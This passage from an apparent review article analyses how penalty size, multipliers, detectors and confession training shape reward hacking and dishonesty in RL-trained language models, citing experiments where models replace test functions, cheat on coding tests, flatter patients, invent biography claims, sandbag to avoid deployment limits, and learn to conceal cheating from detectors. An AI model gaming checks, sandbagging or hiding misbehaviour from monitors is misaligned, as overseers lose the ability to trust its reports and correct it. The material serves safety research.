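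A legislature that raised a fine every year until recorded offenses fell to a target would be using much the same method. The fine would eventually exceed what offenders could pay, whereas μ has no natural limit. But both methods depend on recorded violations. If the detector caught only one lie in twenty, it would flag 5 percent of the answers from a policy that always lied. That is below the ceiling, so μ would stay at zero.

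### Why a finite multiplier is normally enough

For any μ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the best reward a policy can earn within the ceiling, because such a policy has nothing subtracted. The best multiplier is the μ that minimizes this upper bound, and any remaining difference between the bound and that reward is the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the ceiling. The proof relies on there being, for any two policies, a third whose average rewards and costs lie between theirs.

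The same argument limits the size of μ. Suppose some policy earns R₀ and stays below the ceiling by a margin m, while the best policy within the ceiling earns R*. At the best multiplier no policy's Lagrangian exceeds R*, so R₀ + μm ≤ R*, and therefore

μ ≤ (R* − R₀)/m.

In the example, a fully honest policy earns 0.3 and triggers flags on 5 percent of its answers, which leaves a margin of 0.05 below the ceiling. The best policy within the ceiling lies about 6 percent of the time and earns 0.341. Dividing the difference in earnings, 0.041, by the margin gives a bound of 0.82, the same as the deterrence threshold. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) uses a similar bound to show that multipliers stay finite throughout an idealized training process.

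A stricter ceiling can leave many tasks undone. The detector flags 5 percent of honest work, so a policy can meet a ceiling of 3 percent only by sometimes submitting an empty answer. The best policy does this on 40 percent of tasks. The multiplier has to reach 6, the point at which honest work earns no more than an empty answer.

Many implementations cap the multiplier μ. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) does so because μ would otherwise grow without limit where no safe action exists. A cap below the required value brings back the problem of the maximal fine. If the detector catches only 20 percent of lies, the required μ is 4.67. With a cap of 2, a lie earns 0.6 on average and honest work earns 0.2, so the policy keeps lying. The detector then flags twice as many answers as the ceiling allows, and μ stays at 2. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, calls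 this state saturated because the cap, rather than the ceiling, determines the outcome.

The theorem guarantees a small duality gap for neural networks only if the network can closely imitate any policy, and Paternain and colleagues note that most networks in use cannot do this. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is not zero because the policy must satisfy the constraint in the worst of several possible environments.

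### Why the multiplier oscillates

Training may not settle on a suitable μ even when one exists. In the example with the accurate detector, the policy becomes honest when μ reaches 1.2. The flag rate then drops to 5 percent, and μ falls by 0.025 per update. After 16 updates μ is 0.8, and lying again yields more reward than honesty, even after the penalty. If the policy responded at once, this cycle would repeat every 17 updates, with one batch of lies and 16 honest batches. The average flag rate would be exactly 10 percent, but the finished model would either always lie or never lie, depending on when training stopped.

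Real policies change more gradually, but a slow response also causes swings. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports that oscillation and overshoot lead to violations during training. Its update also reacts to the current size of the violation and how quickly it is changing, which dampens the swings. Instability remains a widely recognized difficulty even with a single multiplier, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce the instability, tested only in simulation.

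### Fitting a heavy penalty on a bounded scale

To keep rewards small when μ is large, programs often divide by 1 + μ, as in the rescaling described earlier:

(R − μC)/(1 + μ).

When the task reward and the cost are both between 0 and 1, the result stays between −1 and 1, and the best policy does not change. The table assumes that honest work earns 0 and that the detector never flags it.

| μ | Weight of the task reward | Weight of dishonesty | Uncaught lie | Caught lie | Detection rate at which lying breaks even |
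|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 11% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.98 | 1% |

At μ = 9, the task reward keeps a tenth of the weight. A caught lie scores 0.9 less than an uncaught one, which is nine times the gain of 0.1 from lying. The penalty is harsher relative to the gain because the gain has shrunk. A court cannot do this because it cannot reduce what a thief gains from a theft. The closest legal parallel is a principal who makes a prize less valuable so that fewer applicants lie to win it. That principal gives up something of value, while the developer gives up part of the training signal for the task.

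Dividing all the rewards by 1 + μ does not get around GRPO's normalization, which produces the same advantages either way. A penalty for drifting from the original model can also reintroduce a limit. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) divide by 1 + μ and split the drift penalty equally between reward and cost, so its weight stays the same at every μ. As μ grows, the average score of a lie then falls at most q − f below that of honest work, where the detector flags lies at rate q and honest outputs at rate f.

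With a drift penalty of weight w, the best policy multiplies the original ratio of lies to honest answers by exp(score difference/w). If lies and honest answers are equally common at first and w is 0.1, a very large μ reduces lies to about 0.02 percent of answers when q − f is 0.85. When q − f is 0.1, lies remain at about 27 percent or more, however large μ becomes.

### From Safe RLHF to constrained GRPO

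Dai and colleagues applied a multiplier to harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a separate model to predict each. Lying and cheating were only one example of harm within 14 categories that also included violence and financial crime. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful. Each round used new data, and the second and third rounds included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the multiplier alone does not explain the improvement.

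A comparison of the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100 is more informative. Weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight can produce the same final policy as a multiplier, so the multiplier's advantage probably came from adjusting the weight during training or from gaps between the tested weights.

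GRPO, which became popular later, makes multipliers harder to use. Han trained a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. On harmful requests, the task reward was 1 − p, where p is a scorer's estimate of the probability that the answer gave harmful help, and the penalty was μp, where μ is the multiplier. The total reward is 1 − (1 + μ)p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which contains the same factor, 1 + μ, so the multiplier cancels out. In three runs the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet 10.2 percent of answers to held-out adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9 percent for ordinary GRPO with no ceiling.

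*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with the separate normalization described earlier. Its multipliers work like the 1/(1 + μ) rescaling, since the weights of the reward and all the costs add up to one. Girgis and colleagues report that the method stayed closer to the specified limits in a grid game, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task while maintaining or improving task performance. They acknowledge that separate normalization does not preserve the original Lagrangian exactly, so the theorem on the duality gap does not directly apply.

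Separate normalization alone lowered the harmful share to only 7.6 percent in Han's runs, because the scorer was biased. Han had also set a ceiling of 10 percent on refusals of harmless requests, but the scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so meeting the ceiling would have required a true rate of −6 percent. The multiplier for refusals therefore kept rising, even though the model refused only about 2 percent of harmless requests, and this made the ceiling on harm harder to meet. After Han corrected the scorer's estimates with a few hundred labeled answers, the harmful share fell to 4.8 percent. A scorer that ranks answers well enough for a fixed penalty can still be useless for enforcing a ceiling, because that requires its average to be accurate.

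Task performance fell only slightly in these runs. Refusals on 100 held-out harmless requests rose from 1.3 to 4.0 percent on average, and scores on a general test did not change. Other work shows a clearer trade-off. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), a looser limit on harm made a language model more helpful but less harmless. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties made a simulated running robot safer but lowered its reward.

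### Ending the episode

A program can also punish a violation by cutting off the policy's future rewards, as in the robot training described earlier. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends the episode at the first violation. According to *CaT*, this rule can be overly cautious, and a robot trained under it learns nothing about recovering from a violation. *CaT* instead cuts off future rewards with a probability that grows with the size of the violation, up to a cap. If the cap is 25 percent, a violation reduces the expected remaining reward by at most a quarter.

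The threat weakens as an episode nears its end. Suppose an agent works through a long list of tasks. A lie earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and the detector catches one lie in ten. A caught lie forfeits the reward for that task and all later ones. If V is the expected reward from later tasks, honesty earns 0.3 + V on average and lying earns 0.9(1 + V), so honesty pays only if V is greater than 6. Working backward from the last task shows that the agent does best by being honest until 11 tasks remain and then lying on all of them. A final payment of more than 6, which a caught agent would lose, would keep it honest to the end, much as a forfeitable pension deters an official about to retire.

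The way violations are combined can further weaken the threat of termination. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses *CaT* with many constraints and sets the probability of termination from the worst current violation rather than the sum of violations. This keeps the probability from becoming too high, but a policy that is already violating one constraint badly can violate others slightly without raising it.

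*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that the risk of termination scales down penalties as well as rewards. If a step has a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, its total is −2. A violation with a termination probability of 50 percent shrinks that to −1, so the robot gains by violating the constraint. The paper solves this by rewarding good conduct instead of penalizing bad conduct, so that every term is at least zero and a violation can only reduce the total.

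The parallel with dismissal is imperfect, because a dismissed worker has to look for another job, while each training episode starts with the full reward at stake, whatever happened in the last one. In *CaT* the robot keeps moving, and the program treats its future rewards as lost only when it calculates the update.

### Paying nothing for a lie

A model that answers a single question has no later rewards to lose, so ending the episode can cost it only the reward for that answer. Lying then earns 1 − q on average, and the designer can still deter it by paying for honest failures, like a principal who lets some honest weak claims win. If honest work succeeds with probability h and an honest admission of failure earns a, honesty pays when h + (1 − h)a ≥ 1 − q, or

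a ≥ (1 − q − h)/(1 − h).

With h = 0.3 and no false flags, this gives:

| Detection probability q | Reward needed for an honest failure | Extra reward for succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.14 |

No reward has to be negative, even at a detection rate of 10 percent. But the policy then has little incentive to attempt difficult tasks, because trying earns only about 0.04 more on average than reporting failure immediately. If a policy can submit "I failed" without trying, even a small grader bias could make that the best strategy.

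In law, this resembles confiscating the proceeds of an offense without adding a fine, while also paying honest people more. An employer or a state has to fund that extra pay. Reward points cost a developer no money, but using them this way weakens the incentive to solve the task. In GRPO, a reward of zero still pushes down the probability of a lie whenever the other answers in its group earn more. If the lie were dropped from the batch instead, that sample would have no effect on its probability.

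### Paying separately for an admission

OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions keeps the reward for the original answer unchanged. The model then writes a report on whether its answer met each requirement and where it was uncertain, and a judge rewards this report only for honesty. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks and used a quarter of the training to reward its reports instead of its answers.

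The separation removes most of the gain from denying a violation. Suppose a model has earned a task reward of 1 by cheating, and the judge accepts an honest confession 90 percent of the time and a false denial 50 percent of the time. An accepted report earns c. If the model lost the task reward by confessing, it would earn 0.9c on average by confessing and 1 + 0.5c by denying, so c would have to be greater than 2.5 for confession to be the better choice. If the model keeps the task reward either way, any positive c is enough.

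Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why confessing may be easy even when the task is hard. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of passing the tests by cheating, cheating has the higher expected reward. But a model that has cheated can show exactly how it did so. Reporting honestly is then the best strategy as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more often than false denials.

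One experiment used the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the actual count, and the judge became worse at noticing failures in the answers. The accuracy of the confessions still rose to nearly 100 percent.

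A later analysis compared confessions before and after training on several types of bad behavior that the training had not targeted. Training generally made the model more likely to say that its misbehavior had caused it to fail a requirement. The exception was a test of whether a model deliberately does badly to avoid a restriction on its deployment, where the trained model often admitted to wrong answers without giving the reason. Barak and colleagues also found that models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they had intentionally broken a rule.

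The argument assumes that it is hard to get a false denial past the judge. A confession points to something the judge can check, but checking a claim that nothing went wrong can be as hard as checking the original answer. If a model learns which denials the judge will accept, the 50 percent in the example could rise above 90, and denial would become the better strategy. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises a separate concern, that confession training changes the weights the model uses for its tasks and could in theory make it worse at them. To avoid this, the paper puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off during normal work.

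Barak and colleagues compare confessions to an anonymous tip line that the model uses to turn itself in. The closest legal remedy is leniency for offenders who report themselves. Leniency usually reduces a punishment that the offender still faces, whereas the model faces none and keeps what it gained by cheating. Confessions therefore reveal violations without deterring them. A developer could use them to fix the tests that the model exploited, which would lower the gain from cheating in later training. But if the program subtracted points from an answer as soon as the model confessed, the reward for confessing would again have to exceed the points lost.

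## Experiments on penalty size in language models that can cheat

Several experiments train language models that can earn reward dishonestly, and vary either the penalty for dishonesty or the detector that triggers it. Most of them measure cheating on programming tests as a stand-in for lying. If a program passes the tests without solving the problem, researchers can expose it by running more tests that the model never saw. But a model can cheat on a test without saying anything false, so these results may not carry over to lying.

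The coding models have only three to eight billion parameters, and most runs last no more than 400 training steps. No experiment pairs a very heavy penalty with a detector that catches only a few percent of cheats, the combination that Becker's argument for high fines recommends.

### From half the reward to ten times the reward

Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, training Qwen3-8B with GRPO and the reward R − λψ introduced at the start. The model had up to three tries at each problem and saw a failed test after each unsuccessful one. It could change its program but not the tests. Every 20 steps, the researchers evaluated the model on 60 new problems, and another language model judged whether the programs that passed were honest.

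The prompt told the model that any program passing the visible tests counted as a success, even one that recognized the example inputs and printed the expected outputs. Before RL, about 22 percent of the model's solutions took such shortcuts, compared with about 1 percent when the prompt didn't include that permission. The penalty therefore taught the model to give up a shortcut that its instructions allowed, which is different from teaching it not to deceive.

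The table gives results for the "mixed" setting, which included the problems with a deliberately wrong visible test. The generation detector reads the model's internal states as it writes code, and the question detector relies on asking the model about truthfulness. The cheating share is the percentage of passing programs in which the model cheated, and honest passes are a percentage of all attempts. Both are averages over the tests from step 20 to step 120.

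| Penalty weight λ | Cheating share, generation detector | Honest passes | Cheating share, question detector | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 81.6% | 8.2% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 38.8% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 28.5% |

With the generation detector, a penalty of half the reward had almost no effect, while a penalty of ten times the reward (λ = 10) nearly eliminated cheating and more than tripled honest passes. Some honest passes failed the hidden tests, but about 16 percent of attempts at the larger penalty were honest and passed them, compared with 3 to 6 percent without a penalty.

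Jiang and colleagues explain the weak results at low λ by comparing a caught cheat with an honest failure. The detector's score cannot exceed 1, so at λ = 1 a successful cheat earns at least 0, and an honest failure earns at most 0. GRPO's normalization preserves this order. Therefore, if a group contains only cheats and honest failures, the update makes cheating more likely even when the detector catches every cheat.

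At λ = 1, the cheating share averaged 29.8 percent but had fallen steeply to 7.0 percent at step 120. When the researchers continued some of these runs, the share was 0.0 percent over steps 260 to 360, with 21.3 percent honest passes. With the question detector at the same weight, cheating was 50.9 percent and honest passes were 12.5 percent. The comparison is based on a handful of runs, and the confidence interval for the difference in cheating is about 1 to 100 percentage points.

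In a second setting, all the visible tests were correct. With the generation detector, the cheating share was 2.4 percent at λ = 2 and 4.7 percent at λ = 10, and the share of honest passes was 28.7 percent at both weights. The paper's appendix, which covers fewer runs at λ = 2, reports 4.0 percent cheating at that weight. It also reports 93.4 percent cheating without a penalty, compared with 85.1 percent in the main text. With either set of figures, λ = 2 did about as well as λ = 10. The discrepancies matter more for the question detector, for which the main text reports 15.5 percent cheating at λ = 2 and the appendix reports 2.8 percent.

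The larger penalty may have added so little because a penalty of twice the reward already makes a typical caught cheat score below an honest failure, or because GRPO's limit on advantages leaves little room for a larger penalty to have more effect. These runs cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Jiang and colleagues also tried the question detector on another model, Qwen3.5-4B, using short programming problems that showed one test and hid the rest. Without a penalty, seven of ten runs ended in cheating, two solved almost nothing and one stayed honest. At λ = 10, two ended in cheating, one solved almost nothing and seven stayed honest. The average share of problems on which programs passed every test rose from about 1 percent to about 29 percent.

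### Checking the threshold formula

The threshold formula, λ > (1 − h)/(q − f), and the reported detector scores give the success rate at which honest work matches cheating for a given λ.

At λ = 1, the generation detector gave successful cheats an average score of 0.89, honest passes 0.01 and failures 0.05. The average reward was therefore 0.11 for a successful cheat, 0.99 for an honest pass and −0.05 for a failure. With these rewards, honest work has a higher average reward than cheating if it succeeds more than about 15 percent of the time, which is the break-even rate. The table compares break-even rates with the cheating share over steps 140 to 240 in the mixed setting.

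| Detector and penalty weight | Success rate at which honesty pays | Cheating share |
|---|---|---|
| Generation detector, λ = 0.5 | 60% | 94.8% |
| Question detector, λ = 0.5 | 70% | 40.9% |
| Generation detector, λ = 1 | 15% | 0.7% |
| Question detector, λ = 1 | 43% | 37.5% |

Policies that had mostly stopped cheating solved roughly 20 to 30 percent of the test problems honestly. Of the four, only the generation detector at λ = 1 has a break-even rate below that range and almost no cheating. At λ = 10, honest attempts should have a higher expected reward than cheating at any success rate, and the cheating share was 0.7 percent with either detector.

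The formula also explains how cheating could disappear at λ = 1 even though a cheat still outranks an honest failure. On problems with a wrong visible test, honest work never passes, so cheating remained the better choice. The 60 test problems included none of these, so the figure of 0.0 percent does not show that the policies stopped cheating on such problems.

The results at λ = 0.5 fit less well. Cheating should have increased reward with both detectors, and slightly more with the question detector, but runs with the question detector cheated less than half as often as the others. Jiang and colleagues do not explain this. Only five runs per detector lasted that long, and those with the question detector ranged from almost no cheating to almost constant cheating. The scores also come from the same experiments as the outcomes, so the comparison checks consistency rather than forecasting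 results.

### When honest code pays the penalty

A larger λ also magnifies the detector's mistakes. In the setting with correct tests and λ = 10, the question detector deducted an average of 1.99 points from honest passing programs late in the first 120 steps, more than the 1 point they received for passing. It gave only 2.9 percent of these programs a cheating score of 0.5 or more. The deduction came mainly from an average score of about 0.2, multiplied by ten. The generation detector deducted 0.05 points from honest programs.

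In ten pairs of longer runs, honest passes under the question detector fell from 18.5 percent of attempts at step 120 to 2.2 percent at step 360, while attempts with no program rose from 41 to 90 percent. Under the generation detector, honest passes fell only from 24.3 to 21.8 percent. Submitting nothing earns a better reward than honest work once the reward for honest work falls below zero.

With the same question detector, a smaller penalty did less damage to honest work and allowed only slightly more cheating. Over steps 260 to 360, the runs at λ = 2 had 16.8 percent honest passes and a cheating share of 0.8 percent, compared with 6.2 and 0.6 percent at λ = 10.

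Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies at λ = 10. Retraining the question detector on more complete labels raised honest passes late in training to 26.2 percent, with a cheating share of 0.5 percent. Penalizing only the part of the score above 0.5 raised honest passes to 17.1 percent, with a cheating share of 5.2 percent. The better detector therefore avoided most of the trade-off between honest passes and cheating, while exempting low scores increased honest passes but also allowed more cheating.

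### A penalty that only takes back the gain

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a model that had no permission to cheat. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, with 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The prompt named the function that would run the tests. If the model's program defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real tests.

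A first version of the experiment, in 2025, used 200 training steps and three runs per setting. Without intervention, the model cheated on about 79 percent of test problems. A penalty based on a perfect detector reduced this to about 0 percent. With a simulated detector that was 90 percent accurate, one of the three runs still ended in widespread cheating, which the researchers attributed to the penalty being too small.

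A caught cheat lost the 3 points for passing but kept the 0.5 for compiling. If the detector catches nine cheats in ten, a cheat earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average, while an ordinary wrong program earns 0.5. The update therefore favors cheats over honest failures. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average to −0.1. The original penalty only took back the gain, so cheating that sometimes escaped detection still paid.

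Honest work can also succeed, however. In the later paper, Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earned about 1.25 points when cheating typically broke out. At that stage, honest attempts solved about 35 percent of the problems, and the figure matches a detector that wrongly penalizes one honest attempt in ten:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

At a success rate of 20 percent, the same calculation gives 0.8, exactly what cheating earned. The model's average success rate before training was 20 percent, so the two strategies initially earned the same reward on average. On harder problems, cheating earned more. With the rewards so close, it is plausible that chance determined which runs failed.

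The next table applies the threshold formula to several detectors from the 2026 paper when honest work succeeds 20 percent of the time. λ is in multiples of the 3-point reward. The real detector is a classifier that takes the model's internal states as input and was trained on unrelated examples of deception. Its threshold for flagging an output can be strict or loose.

| Detector | Cheats flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Penalty weight λ needed |
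|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Real, loose | 88% | 40% | 1.7 |
| Real, standard | 51% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Real, strict | 13% | 1% | 6.6 |

Wong and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, with ten runs of 400 steps for each setting. Low weights and strict thresholds did not reduce cheating, which agrees with the table, where a weight of 0.5 is too small even for a perfect detector and none of the three weights is large enough for the strict detector. Higher weights and looser thresholds were more effective. But when the penalty was proportional to the detector's score and had a weight of 2, 40 percent of the runs ended with a model that returned only wrong programs.

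The real detectors did no better than simulated ones with the same or lower accuracy, and often did worse. The simulated detectors made random mistakes, while a real detector's mistakes follow patterns. Penalties can also teach a model to conceal its cheating, which lowers q.

### Penalizing a flagged answer or dropping it

A program can also drop flagged answers from the batch so that they do not affect the update. This is gentler than a penalty because being caught does not directly make a cheat less probable. A cheat that the detector misses still gets full reward, so the update can make it more probable. If the detector flags 90 percent of cheats and 10 percent of honest answers, 10 percent of cheats and 90 percent of honest successes remain in the batch. Dropping flagged answers can work if honest successes are common enough to outweigh the remaining cheats.

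In the 2025 experiments, dropping flagged answers left a cheating rate of 0.9 percent even with a perfect detector, compared with about 0 percent under the penalty. Those runs dropped only programs that failed the real tests, so correct programs that replaced the tests stayed in the batch, and replacing tests could still become more common. Across all detectors, cheating exceeded 20 percent in four runs that dropped flagged answers and in one that penalized them.

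Dropping flagged samples did less harm to honest learning than penalizing them. At the same detector accuracy, models trained by dropping solved about 2.3 percentage points more test problems than models trained with penalties. Penalizing an honest program by mistake pushes the policy away from whatever that program contained, while dropping it only wastes the sample. Dropping too many samples also causes problems. In one run, the detector flagged more than half of the batch, and the few cheats it missed had a large influence on the update.

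In the 2026 experiments, the model still learned to cheat in some runs that dropped answers flagged by the internal-state detector. When a second language model judged the answers, dropping flagged answers worked no better than penalizing them. Wong and colleagues still recommend dropping flagged answers when using internal-state detectors, and they also advise setting detectors to flag many answers. The second recommendation is easier to follow when flagged answers are dropped, because a false alarm then removes only one sample.

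### Making honest work pay more

A developer can also lower the required λ by choosing problems that the model can solve honestly. Wong and colleagues switched to easier problems, which raised the initial success rate from 20 to 49 percent. With a 90 percent accurate detector, this lowers the required λ from 1.0 to 0.64. Without any penalty, 60 percent of runs learned to cheat on the easier problems, compared with all runs on the harder ones.

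The formula does not explain that last result. Without a penalty, a successful cheat earns more than honest work on any problem that the model sometimes fails, so the model should eventually learn to cheat in every run. The learning process is probably the reason. A cheat's advantage over the group average is smaller when honest answers often succeed, and training cannot reinforce a cheat until the model happens to try it. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems made little difference.

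Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, found a similar effect in two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which could also rewrite their tests. At first the models tried to cheat but wrote tests that their own programs failed. They then turned to honest solutions, and after about 25 steps they returned to cheating with tests that any program would pass. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct programs could count in each update, the models returned to cheating sooner. With easier problems, only Llama returned to cheating.

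They also compared two ways of penalizing a suspicious answer. Both use how many standard deviations the answer's detector score is above the group's average, and both change the reward before GRPO normalizes it. The additive version subtracts twice that number from the reward. The multiplicative version multiplies the reward by a factor that is zero or negative for any answer scoring above the average.

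| Model | No penalty | Additive penalty | Multiplicative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% |

The percentages give the share of test problems on which the trained model cheated. The difference between the penalties makes sense given their sizes. A cheat with a score one standard deviation above the average would earn 3.5 points without a penalty. The additive version reduces this to 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. The multiplicative version reduces it to about −1.6. Both versions use the same setting of 2, but for this cheat the effective penalty is 2 points in the additive version and 5.1 in the multiplicative version.

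Neither penalty eliminated cheating, perhaps because the score is relative to the group. When most answers in a group cheat, many of them fall below the average and receive no penalty.

### Flattery, invented facts and guesses

Two of the settings in the 2026 paper by Wong and colleagues are closer to lying. In the first, Qwen3-4B answers medical questions from patients who suggest a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1 point if it agrees with a physician's answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. Before training, the model answered about 25 percent of the harder questions correctly, so when the patient's suggestion was wrong, an honest attempt earned about 0.25 points on average, while agreeing earned 0.5. On the easiest questions, which the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time before training, an honest attempt earned slightly more than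 agreeing.

The first internal-state detector did not reduce flattery. On separate test answers, it had flagged 18 percent of the flattering ones and 10 percent of the honest ones. With a looser threshold, it flagged 75 and 48 percent, which widened the gap from 8 to 27 points. Wong and colleagues combined this threshold with easier questions and dropped the flagged answers instead of penalizing them. Flattery fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a detector, to about the level of a model trained without the bonus for agreeing. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points, although the detector had flagged almost half of the honest test answers.

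In the second setting, the model writes short biographies and earns points for detail, accuracy and quality. The detail score rises with the number of factual claims, up to 15, whether or not they are true. The accuracy score is the share of claims that a Wikipedia excerpt supports. It cannot fall below zero, so the model can lose at most 1 point by inventing claims.

Suppose the model can correctly state five facts about a person. A biography with only those facts earns 0.33 for detail and 1 for accuracy. Adding ten invented claims raises detail to 1 and lowers accuracy to 0.33, so the total stays at 1.33. Wong and colleagues created an incentive to invent claims by doubling the weight of detail. The accurate biography then earns 1.67, and the one with invented claims earns 2.33. After the model was trained on this reward, the excerpt supported only 11 percent of its claims, down from 23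 percent.

Correcting the weights worked better than either detector. A penalty from a stronger judge with a looser threshold, combined with easier subjects, cut the share of biographies full of invented claims by 86.2 percentage points. The share of supported claims rose to 32 percent, still below the 49 percent of a model trained with equal weights. The internal-state detector reduced the share of biographies full of invented claims by only about 9 points. It had caught 68 percent of invented claims in a test before training, but only about 30 percent of those that appeared during training.

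Other experiments penalize wrong answers directly, without a separate lie detector. *TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains four "I don't know" responses, one correct answer and three wrong ones. The group's mean reward is −0.25, so the "I don't know" responses have a positive advantage, while the attempts to answer have an average reward of −0.5 and become less probable overall. If wrong answers earned 0, the group's mean would be 0.125 and the attempts would average 0.25, so training would favor guessing.

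During training with this reward, the share of uncertain answers rose for one group of questions and fell for another, so the penalty did not simply teach the model to decline everything. However, the earlier calculation for tests implies that, at this penalty, guessing still has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the model is more than 50 percent sure.
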